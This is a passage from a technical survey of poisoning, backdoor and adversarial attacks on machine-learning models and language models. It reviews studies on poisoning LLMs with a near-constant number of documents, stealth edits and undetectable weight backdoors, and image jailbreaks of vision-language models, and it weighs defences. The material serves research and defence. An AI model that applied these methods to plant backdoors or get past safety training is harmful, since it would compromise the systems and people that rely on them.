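The theories so far measure the attacker's strength as a share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents was a better guide than their share of the data to whether a backdoor would work in a language model.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text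 is hard to predict, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The amount of data grew with the size of the model, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. The count might have stayed constant because larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution of the poison by additional clean data. Souly and colleagues partly separated these effects by training the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of data. The fourfold difference in clean data had little effect on the attack.

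Other experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

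Hoang's threshold would suggest that the attack should have become harder as the models grew. From the smallest model to the largest, the parameters and the clean data both grew about 22-fold, while the amount of poisoned data stayed the same. The threshold number of parameters rises with the square of the ratio of clean to poisoned data, so it grew about 470-fold.

The two results concern different goals. An attacker who wants to steer a whole model to a chosen target has to outweigh every clean example that moves the model away from that target. A backdoor changes the model's response to a phrase that clean documents almost never contain, so those documents do little to counteract it. Adding more clean data would therefore give little protection, whatever the model's size. An attack on a common topic might need much more poison, because clean documents about that topic would counteract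 it.

Souly and colleagues argue that larger training sets make these attacks easier, since an attacker needs the same number of documents and has more places to put them. They tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, and only simple behaviours that are easy to measure. They did not test whether backdoors from early training survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data.

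### Damage to ordinary performance

Poisoned data can also make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied this in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*. They trained pairs of language models with the same design and training schedule, one on clean data and one with a share ρ of the data corrupted, then compared their perplexity on clean text.

The relative increase in perplexity at poison rate ρ was approximately Cρ^a, where a was usually not a whole number. When Halder and colleagues compared models of different sizes at matched points in training, both C and a were higher for larger models. A higher C means more damage at ρ = 1, but a higher a means that the damage falls faster as ρ decreases. If the fits held at every rate, the curves for a small and a large model would cross, and below the crossing the larger model would have the smaller relative increase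 in perplexity. C and a also changed during training, so a single measurement doesn't show how sensitive a model of a given size is to poisoning.

A fractional exponent is unexpected. If the training loss depends smoothly on ρ, a small amount of poison moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to ρ. The clean model minimizes the clean loss, so moving its parameters a small distance t raises that loss by an amount proportional to t². The damage should therefore be proportional to ρ², so that halving the poison quarters the damage. Halder and colleagues prove this under standard conditions and infer that something less smooth must be happening in language models.

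They propose that the cause is a combination of rare, extreme examples and a limit on how much any single example can influence the model. A low limit discards useful information from extreme honest examples, while a high limit gives poisoned examples more influence. The best limit depends on ρ, and this dependence can produce a fractional exponent.

To work this out exactly, they analysed a linear regression problem in which each example involves only one of the p coordinates. The size of an honest example exceeds t with probability t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme examples. With the best limit, the damage depends on the ratio of parameters to examples:

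- if p/n stays fixed as the poison rate falls, the damage is proportional to ρ^(q/(q+2));
- if examples far outnumber parameters, it is proportional to ρ^(2−2/q).

The table shows how much the damage falls when the defender removes 99% of the poison. In the smooth case, the damage would fall by a factor of 10,000.

| q | Fixed ratio of parameters to examples | Examples far outnumber parameters |
|---|---|---|
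| 2 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 3 | 16 times | 460 times |
| 4 | 22 times | 1,000 times |

When the ratio is fixed, each coordinate has only a few clean examples, and a single poisoned one can ruin it. Reducing the poison lowers the number of ruined coordinates but not the error in each one. When examples are plentiful, every coordinate contains some poison, but many clean examples dilute it. High dimension therefore makes this model more fragile at low poison rates, unless q is below about 1.24, in which case it makes the model less fragile. Simulations matched both exponents.

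The connection to language models is a hypothesis. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a finite time acts like the limit in the regression problem, because training has not yet settled the parameters in directions where the loss is nearly flat. They found evidence of many such directions in a model with 168 million parameters. They caution that the measured power law may not hold at very small poison rates.

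This kind of damage would be a poor warning of a backdoor. Suppose that corrupting 10% of the data raised perplexity by 10%, and that this increase shrank only in proportion to √ρ, where ρ is the corrupted share of the data. A share of 0.00016% was enough for a backdoor in the model with 13 billion parameters, and it would raise perplexity on clean text by only 0.04%.

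## Backdoors and edits hidden among many directions

An attacker who can change a model's weights directly does not need to poison its training data. The attacker might work for the developer, run the service that trains the model, or upload an altered copy to a public repository. In high dimension, the owner's tests can easily miss the change. Each layer of a network turns the input into a vector of k features. If the attacker ties the new behaviour to a random direction among those features, the feature vectors of ordinary inputs are almost perpendicular to it and do not trigger the behaviour. With 200 features, the chance that a given feature vector has a cosine above 0.3 with the secret direction is below 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 features, it is below 1 in 10^21.

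### Stealth attacks

Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gave the name "stealth attack" to an edit that changes a model's answer on one trigger input but not on the owner's secret validation set. In their theorem, the attacker alters or adds a single unit and knows only that the validation set has at most M inputs. If all feature vectors lie in a ball of radius 1 and the trigger's features are a random point in that ball, the attack succeeds with probability at least

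1 − M · (1/(2γ))^k.

Here γ is a number below 1 that the attacker chooses, and a higher γ makes the edit more selective.

The proof compares volumes. A validation input can reveal the edit only if the trigger's features fall inside a certain ball of radius at most 1/(2γ). That ball holds at most (1/(2γ))^k of the volume of the unit ball, and there is one such ball for each of the M validation inputs. With γ = 0.9, the guarantee disappears once the owner has about 360 validation inputs if k is 10, 127,000 if k is 20, or 3 × 10^25 if k is 100.

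The dimension in this bound is the number of features in the layer under attack, not the input dimension d or the number of parameters p. Unlike the theorems about concentration of measure, this theorem assumes nothing about how the data are distributed, because the attacker supplies the randomness. It assumes only that the attacker can find an input whose features match the random point.

Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, allowed for an imperfect match and for triggers that resemble a chosen image. Suppose the features of the validation inputs lie within a distance R of some centre, and the trigger's features lie at a distance δR from it in a random direction. Writing c for γδ, the probability of success with a perfect match is at least about

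1 − M · (1 − c²)^((k−1)/2) / (c√(2πk)).

The table gives this guarantee for c = 0.3, the value in one of their experiments.

| Features, k | 1,000 validation inputs | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | none | none |
| 150 | 90.3% | 3.4% | none |
| 200 | 99.2% | 92.1% | none |
| 300 | above 99.99% | 99.9% | 94.2% |

The owner's validation set has to grow exponentially with k to keep up. The attacker can also move c closer to 1, which makes the guarantee as close to certain as desired even when k is small, but this requires larger weights and a very precise match.

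The theorem's guarantee depends heavily on how precise the match is. With 200 features and 2,500 validation inputs, the guaranteed success rate is 98% for a perfect match, 95.6% if the match is off by 1%, and 10.5% if it is off by 5%. Tyukin and colleagues raise the guarantee for a 5% error to 99% by assuming that the validation features are random and well spread. Under that assumption, the trigger can differ from an ordinary image in only five feature directions and still have a guaranteed success rate of 62%.

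They then attacked trained networks. On MNIST, with 200 features and 2,475 validation images, all 20 attacks succeeded when they added a unit to the network, and 17 of 20 succeeded when they overwrote an existing one. On CIFAR-10, 13 of 20 attacks left the added unit inactive on all 1,000 validation images. That network had 128 features, but an average of only about nine were active per image, so the attacker had a much smaller space to work with than one of 128 dimensions.

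An attacker can overwrite a unit unnoticed only if the network works as well without it. The researchers examined 128 units in the CIFAR-10 network and found 85 that could each be removed on their own without changing any answers on the validation set. Networks with many spare units therefore give an attacker more places to hide an edit.

*Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to edits that change a language model's response to one chosen prompt. It proved that a measure of the features' intrinsic dimension determines how selective such an edit can be. The edits require no retraining and no knowledge of the training data. An owner can use the same method to correct a known mistake without disturbing other answers, so a model that is easy to repair this way is also easy for an attacker to sabotage.

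### What "undetectable" means

A stealth attack gets past a fixed set of tests, but an owner who examined the weights might still notice an odd unit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a malicious trainer could defeat every efficient test, including tests that nobody has invented yet. In their setting, the trainer keeps a secret key that turns any input into a nearby one that the model gets wrong. They define two levels of secrecy, according to what the defender can see:

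- A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that can only query the model can distinguish it from an honestly trained one.
- It is white-box undetectable if the same holds for an algorithm that can read every weight.

"Efficient" means the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. "Black-box" and "white-box" here describe the defender's access, whereas earlier they described the attacker's.

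The black-box result covers any training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography requires the same assumption. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the key. A defender without the key therefore cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, and seeing some backdoored inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones. But a defender who reads the weights may well find the part of the network that checks signatures.

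The white-box results are much narrower and apply only to random-feature models, the networks described earlier whose hidden-layer weights stay at their random starting values. For hidden units that compute cosines, a method called random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in high dimension) are hard. Designers of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the same assumption. For ReLU units, the proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard.

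In sparse PCA, a detector must decide whether random vectors vary equally in all directions or slightly more along one hidden direction. The hidden direction is sparse, meaning it involves only a few coordinates. If it involves 22 of 512 coordinates, there are about 10^38 possible sets to check. Someone with unlimited computing power could try them all, but when the extra variation is weak enough, no known efficient method finds the direction. The evidence that no such method exists comes from a link to the planted clique problem, the problem of detecting whether someone has added a small, fully connected group to a random network. Researchers have long believed that this problem is hard, but nobody has proved it.

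In both white-box constructions, the trainer uses the correct data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. The result also limits robustness certification. Suppose an honest training procedure of this kind produced perfectly robust networks. A backdoored network would have an adversarial example near every input, so a sound certifier would have to reject it. Since no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored networks from the honest ones, a certifier that is both sound and efficient would have to reject nearly all of the honest networks too.

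The advantage of holding the key is less clear. For the cosine network, the trainer needs a change of length about d^a, where the trainer can choose any a above zero. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast this with a distance of about √d for natural adversarial examples. But in the theorems about random networks described earlier, natural errors lie at a Euclidean distance that hardly grows with d for inputs of length √d. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in this construction an efficient attacker without the key can outperform the trainer who holds it.

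### Extensions to deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger form of secrecy for some deep networks. The distribution of backdoored weights is so close to that of honest weights that even a detector with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess. Their proof applies when the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses d inputs to k features, and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.

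Their backdoor lets the trainer take any input and produce a different one with almost the same output. They call such a pair a collision. Collisions exist because there are 2^d ways to assign plus or minus signs to d coordinates, and when d is much larger than the number of features, k, at least one of these patterns almost cancels out in every feature. The trainer knows such a pattern in advance, but anyone else would need an efficient solution to hard lattice problems to find one as good.

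The trainer's advantage over everyone else grows like 2^(d/k). With d = 3,072 and k = 100, the trainer's collisions are about 3 million times closer than anyone else could find, ignoring logarithmic factors and any distortion in the later layers. Secrecy improves much more slowly, because the detector's advantage is of order √(k/d), or about 0.18 here. If the hidden constant were 1, a detector could be right up to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

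The harm depends on what the inputs represent. The two inputs in a pair differ by 1 in every coordinate. For pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, this is a faint change that a good classifier should ignore anyway. The harm is greater if each coordinate takes only a few values, or if another system uses the outputs to check whether two inputs are the same.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add backdoors to ordinary pre-trained image classifiers that make them output a chosen label. They hide sparse secret directions in the fully connected layers at the end of the network and mask them with random noise. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from a reference model with the noise but no backdoor is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

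Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the reference is not a model anyone would ordinarily produce. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that a sound detector has to accept the reference as clean because the noise leaves the model's answers essentially unchanged. This is correct for a detector that must judge a model only by whether it has a backdoor. A repository could adopt a stricter rule and reject any model with unexplained noise in its weights, which would place little burden on honest developers. A defender who has the original weights can also see immediately that the copy is different.

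The theorem is also asymptotic. It shows that a detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but it gives no figure for any particular width. The experiments suggest that the networks tested were not wide enough. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the trigger's success after the defender had trained the final layers for 20 passes over a few hundred clean images.

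| Data and network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with backdoor | Trigger success | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | above 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | above 99% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

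The reference models' accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the original model's. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and for ResNet-18 it would usually distinguish the backdoored model from the reference if the defender knew what accuracy to expect. It would not work for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where the backdoor lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

On average, three published detectors flagged backdoored models only slightly more often than reference models. The difference between the two rates averaged 0.12, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. One detector reached 0.5 in two of the nine settings, but each setting had only ten pairs of models.

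The trigger could change each pixel by up to 24/255, three times the usual limit in robustness tests. An attacker who can read the weights of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network can fool it with a much smaller change and no backdoor. The backdoor gives the attacker a single pattern that works on most images and needs no further computation.

Eggen and colleagues instead have the attacker amplify a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes. They report a high success rate on a ResNet and a vision transformer, with almost no loss of accuracy. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable but cannot prove it, because nobody knows how the weights of trained networks are distributed.

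### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection is infeasible, a defender can try to make any backdoor useless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their method uses the model to find the answer for an input without running the model on that input.

They illustrate it with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at some maximum, and is wrong on 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. Each query looks random, so whoever planted the errors cannot aim them at x and y. All three answers are correct together at least 55% of the time, so the user can repeat this with new values of u and take the most common result.

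Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work if the true labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the input. For yes-or-no inputs, another method covers rules such as shallow decision trees. The defender only needs to query the model, whatever its inner workings. But the proofs require the true labels to have a known structure that links the label at one input to the labels at others. Nobody has found such a structure for photographs, whose labels are not close to any simple formula in the pixels.

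Randomised smoothing is a more familiar way to avoid relying on one answer, and Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a version of it in 2022. Averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of an input neutralises a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the trigger's change to the input. But a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. The trainer can also corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that the model gives the wrong answer on all the noisy copies, with no visible effect on overall accuracy.

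### Fewer dimensions

The stealth-attack bounds depend on k, so Tyukin and colleagues recommend narrower layers and pruning, which removes units the network does not need. *Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) similarly suggests estimating the intrinsic dimension at each layer and reducing it if necessary, so that theorems about high dimension no longer apply.

The experiments only partly support this. When Tyukin and colleagues confined the trigger search on MNIST to fewer feature directions, the success rate fell from 20 out of 20 to 10 out of 20. It returned to 20 out of 20 when they let the trigger's features lie twice as far from those of the original image. Removing the least important unit in the attacked layer changed no answers on the validation set in more than 90% of networks with 400 units in that layer, and in more than 60% of networks with even as few as ten. When removing a unit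 did change answers in a narrow network, it tended to change many of them, so a careless edit would be easier to notice.

### Controlling who trains and edits the model

A simpler defence against later edits is for the owner to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of all the weights, while the model is known to be good, and check it again before use. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so this defence does not depend on dimension. Tyukin and colleagues suggest running such checks while the model is in service.

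A hash does not help if the original trainer was dishonest. Goldwasser and colleagues consider cryptographic proofs that a trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Because their white-box backdoors require tampering only with the random numbers, such a proof must cover those numbers too. The client could supply them, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The client must also specify the whole procedure, and a client who hired the trainer for its expertise may be unable to do so.

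Owners can also use hidden directions. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025) describes direct edits to the weights that mark a vision model as the owner's or lock it against unauthorised use, and gives a theoretical limit on false alarms. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a trainer can prove who made a model by revealing a collision that nobody else could have found, and that checking this claim takes two queries.

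## Language models, image inputs and search by embedding

Most of the attacks described so far change the pixels of an image or the numbers inside a model. Users of a language model usually send text, which the model receives as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10^94 different prompts of 20 tokens. A tester who tried a trillion of them would cover about one in 10^82.

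Having this many possible prompts does not prove that a model is vulnerable. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 10^38 possible inputs, and its designers can still prove that it is correct for all of them. Nobody can prove this for open-ended conversation, because nobody can write down the right answer to every prompt. Without such a proof, the danger depends on how many prompts cause harm and how easily an attacker can find one. If 10^60 of the 10^94 prompts made a model misbehave, random testing would almost certainly miss them all, but an attacker who could tell which changes of wording brought the model closer to misbehaving might find one quickly.

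Inside the model, each token becomes an embedding, a vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. At 512 coordinates per token, a 20-token prompt is a point in a space of 10,240 dimensions, but typed text can reach only isolated points in that space. An attacker who follows the gradient a short way arrives at a vector that matches no token. The earlier arguments about small steps therefore do not apply directly to typed text, but they do apply if the attacker can influence the vectors, which is possible in systems that feed images or retrieved documents to the model as vectors.

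### How much output an attacker can fix

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured how much control such access gives. In each trial, Fort chose a random prompt and a random sequence of target tokens, then used gradient steps to adjust the vectors of the first few prompt tokens to make the model produce exactly the target. The longest target the attacker could force at least half the time grew in proportion to the number of vectors the attacker controlled. This length halved if the attacker could change only half of the coordinates, or if the same change had to force different targets on two prompts.

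To compare models, Fort defined attack resistance as the number of input bits an attacker must control to fix one bit of output. A vector with k coordinates of 16 bits each holds 16k bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits, or about 15.6 in these models. If controlling one vector fixes T output tokens, the attack resistance is

16k / (T · log₂V).

The table gives results for Pythia, a family of research models, and for Microsoft's Phi-1.

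| Model | Parameters | Coordinates per vector | Output tokens fixed per vector | Attack resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |

If an attacker can force any target, attack resistance must be at least 1, because there must be at least as many possible inputs as targets. One 512-coordinate vector holds 8,192 bits, enough to specify 524 tokens, so the 24 tokens in the first row are about 5% of the theoretical maximum.

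When Fort instead replaced whole tokens in the smallest Pythia model, it took about eight of them to determine one output token. Control per position was about 200 times weaker than with vectors, and Fort concludes that tokenisation is in a sense a powerful defence. Measured per bit, however, the token attack was stronger, with a resistance of about 8 compared with 22. Part of this difference may come from how the bits were counted, since both figures would be about 8 if only six of the 16 bits in each vector coordinate affected the output.

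Fort takes these results to support the hypothesis that adversarial examples arise because inputs have many more dimensions than outputs. But the experiments did not limit the size of the changes, so they do not explain why an imperceptible change to an image is enough. They also involved a harder task than most attackers face, since someone who wants a model to comply with a request does not need to dictate the exact words of the answer.

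In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) later made language models comply with harmful requests by controlling 80 vectors at the start of the prompt. The attacks worked on the models they were made for, though their strength varied considerably between runs. Gupta and colleagues measured harmfulness rather than bits of control, so their results do not test Fort's ratio.

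### Images as a second input channel

A vision-language model has an image encoder that turns a picture into vectors, which the language model processes along with the text. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) argued in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that images are a weak link because the space of images is continuous and has many dimensions. In one of the models they used, a 224 by 224 pixel image takes up as much of the input as 32 tokens. There are about 10^362,507 such images, but only 10^128 texts of 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary.

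The continuity of image inputs matters more to an attacker than the number of possible inputs. A text of about 91,000 words has as many possible versions as the image, but an attacker still can't improve it in small steps.

Qi and colleagues tested the argument with 40 harmful instructions on MiniGPT-4, an open model of the time. They optimised images to break its safety training and compared them with a 32-token text optimised for the same goal. The table shows how often the model complied.

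| Type of instruction | Ordinary image | Image changed by up to 16/255 | Image with no limit on changes | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The unlimited image attack did best in every row, although the text attack used about 12 times as much computation. The faint image attack did worse than the text attack at eliciting disinformation. The model also complied with up to half of the requests without any attack, so its safety training was not a demanding test of the attacks. Qi and colleagues caution that better methods of searching through text could narrow the gap.

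Some newer models convert images into tokens from a fixed list, but the attacker still has a continuous channel through the pixels. The encoder computes continuous vectors from the pixels, then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in the list. A faint change to the pixels can move a vector far enough to select a different entry.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes of 2/255 per coordinate reduced one such system's average accuracy on three sets of photographs from 84.1% to zero. After adversarial training of the encoder, accuracy was 77.8% on unaltered images and 65.1% under the same attack. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) describes image attacks that obtained harmful information for 72.5% of prompts from models that turn images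 into tokens. These attacks did better than text attacks with the same objective and took a third of the computation. But the images occupied 50 times as many tokens as the text, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from image inputs being continuous. Defences trained only on text attacks also worked against image attacks.

More recent work shows that defenders can make the image channel much less fragile. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, used adversarial training from the start on image and text data from the web. They report improvements over earlier defences of about 30% in describing attacked images and 20% in answering questions about them. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that adversarial training of a whole vision-language model helped only when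 the model had a robust image encoder. Models with an ordinary encoder got worse on both clean and attacked images. Those trained with a robust encoder also produced much less toxic text under image attacks that the training had not covered.

Malik and colleagues also applied random transformations to images before an ordinary model processed them. This raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The attacker knew the model's weights but did not know about the transformations, so the result may not hold against an attacker who plans for them.

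Whether images are the weaker channel depends on the model. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) compared harmful requests conveyed by pictures with equivalent text requests on six leading models. In one test, two Qwen3-VL models were at least as vulnerable to the pictures as to the text, while Gemini 3 Flash was slightly more vulnerable to the text. These attacks rely on what the pictures depict, so the results probably depend more on how well safety training covers images than on the number of pixels.

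### Carrying an image attack to another model

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether image attacks transfer between more than 40 open vision-language models. The crafted images always worked on the models they were made for but almost never on others, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. The images partly transferred between nearly identical models. When models differed only in some extra training data, the harmfulness score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model the image was made for. Attacking eight very similar models together usually produced an image that also worked on a ninth.

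Gupta and colleagues explain this failure by arguing that high dimension protects the defender. Suppose two models compute the same function, but the internal vectors of one are a random rotation of the other's. A text attack works equally well on both, but an attack on the first model's internal vectors uses a direction that is almost perpendicular to the harmful one in the second. With H coordinates, the effect on the second model is typically about 1/√H of the effect on the first, and half the time it has the wrong sign. If H is 4,096, the average size of the effect is 1.2% of that on the first model, and the chance that it reaches 10% is below three in a billion.

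Gupta and colleagues argue that an image attack on a vision-language model is closer to an attack on internal vectors, because each model learns its own way of passing image vectors to its language model. This would explain why sharing an encoder did not help image attacks carry over between models in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests. Text attacks made for two vision-language models had success rates from 0 to 100% on 14 others.

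Real models are not random rotations of one another, and Gupta and colleagues found that image attacks did transfer between models with closely aligned internal vectors. Cui, Li and colleagues have since made images that work across models and many harmful requests (*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The earlier failures therefore showed that transfer was hard with 2024 methods, and defenders should not rely on it staying hard.

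### Embedding dimension in text classifiers

If more coordinates per token make a model easier to attack, classifiers with longer word vectors should be more vulnerable. Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, trained ten classifiers with word vectors of 100 to 1,100 coordinates to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They attacked each classifier by replacing words with synonyms, then tried the altered reviews on the other nine. They repeated the experiment with Twitter posts.

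| Test | Film reviews | Twitter posts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered text | 91–95% | 78.6–82.0% |
| Under attacks made for the same classifier | 22–33% | 56.4–67.0% |
| Under attacks made for another classifier | 68–86% | 65.0–74.8% |

Vulnerability did not rise with dimension. On film reviews, accuracy under attack was 26% with 100 coordinates and 28% with 1,100. On Twitter posts, it rose from 56.4% with the shortest vectors to 65.4% with the longest. This is unsurprising, because the attacker could only replace words, and the number of available synonyms does not grow with the length of the vectors.

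Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that an attack works well only on classifiers with the same embedding dimension as the one it was made for, and they propose a vote among classifiers of different dimensions as a defence. But they did not try the attacks on a second, separately trained classifier of the same dimension, so the attacks may have worked best on the particular classifier they were made for, rather than on any classifier of that dimension. On film reviews, a vote among five classifiers kept accuracy between 68% and 83%, but those attacks targeted single classifiers, and an attacker could target the vote itself.

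### Longer prompts and larger models

A language model's context window is the longest input it can process. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue that a longer window makes a model more vulnerable to jailbreaking because it gives users, including hostile ones, more room to change the model's behaviour through the prompt. They present this as an intuition, with a citation but no measurements of their own.

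The claim has to be true in one sense. If a longer window leaves the answers to short prompts unchanged, every old attack still works and new ones become possible. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite several studies in which putting examples in the prompt broke safety training, and a longer window has room for more examples. Neither point shows how much the risk grows. A window of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^470,000 prompts, but that count is no better a measure of vulnerability than the 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens.

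Fort placed random text between the attacker's vectors and the output in the smallest Pythia model. The attacker's control stayed constant over the first 100 tokens of distance, then declined with the logarithm of the distance. At 2,000 tokens, one vector still fixed about eight output tokens, a third of the original number. An attack of fixed size gets weaker in a long prompt, while an attacker who controls more of the prompt gains proportionally more control over the output. On this evidence, the share of the prompt that comes from untrusted sources matters more than the prompt's maximum length.

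El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that vulnerability grows with the number of parameters, basing this mainly on privacy and the poisoning results described earlier. In Fort's tests, larger Pythia models generally let an attacker force more output tokens per vector, because their vectors had more coordinates, but attack resistance showed no steady trend. The tests used models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and forced them to output random strings, so they are weak evidence about jailbreaks of current models.

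### Hubs in search by embedding

Many search systems turn queries and stored items into embeddings and return the items whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The theorem about nearest-neighbour classifiers described earlier suggests that small changes can alter these rankings. High dimension also produces hubness, in which a few items tend to be the nearest neighbours of very many others.

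Suppose queries and items are Gaussian, with a variance of 1 in each of 1,000 coordinates. The squared distance from a typical query to a random item is about 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 77. The squared distance from the query to the centre is only about 1,000, so an item at the centre would be the nearest neighbour of practically every query. In two dimensions, about a third of random items would be closer to a typical query than the centre is. Random items in 1,000 dimensions almost never fall near the centre, so natural hubs are only slightly closer to the queries than other items are, but an attacker can construct an item that is much closer.

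Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, did this for systems that search images by caption. They used 5,000 photographs and 25,000 captions as queries. They changed each coordinate of an ordinary photograph by up to 16/255 to bring its embedding close to the average embedding of 100 random captions. With ImageBind, an open embedding model, the altered image was the top result for 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. The share of captions for which the correct photograph came first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%. The correct photograph still appeared among the first ten results almost as often as before, because the attacker added only one image.

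Dimension is only part of the explanation, because the captions also share a common direction. These systems compare vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores length. Two captions have an average cosine of 0.219, and the centre of all the captions has an average cosine of 0.454 with each one. If captions pointed evenly in all directions, their centre would be almost perpendicular to a new caption and would make a useless hub. The altered image reached 0.392, while photographs average only 0.311 with their own captions.

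The figure for correct matches is low because image and text embeddings cluster separately. The attack was much weaker when both queries and stored items were images. With ImageBind, the altered image came first for 5.5% of queries but was among the first ten of about 200 results for 87.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a defence against natural hubs. The defence lowers the score of any item that ranks highly for many queries in a stored sample. The table shows how often the crafted image was the top result for the captions it targeted.

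| Captions targeted | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| All captions | 85.1% | 0% |
| Captions containing a chosen word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| Captions on a chosen topic | 100% | 95.3% |

The defence stops a universal hub because such an item stands out in any sample of queries. A hub for one topic is close to few of the sampled queries, so its score hardly changes. The defence also takes a lot of computation, because the operator has to recompute the scores whenever someone adds an item. With a faster version, the universal hub ranked first for only 3.3% of captions but still reached the top ten for 45.2%. Compressing, blurring or otherwise altering the images reduced ordinary accuracy, and an attacker who prepared for these changes still took first place for 24.6% of captions.

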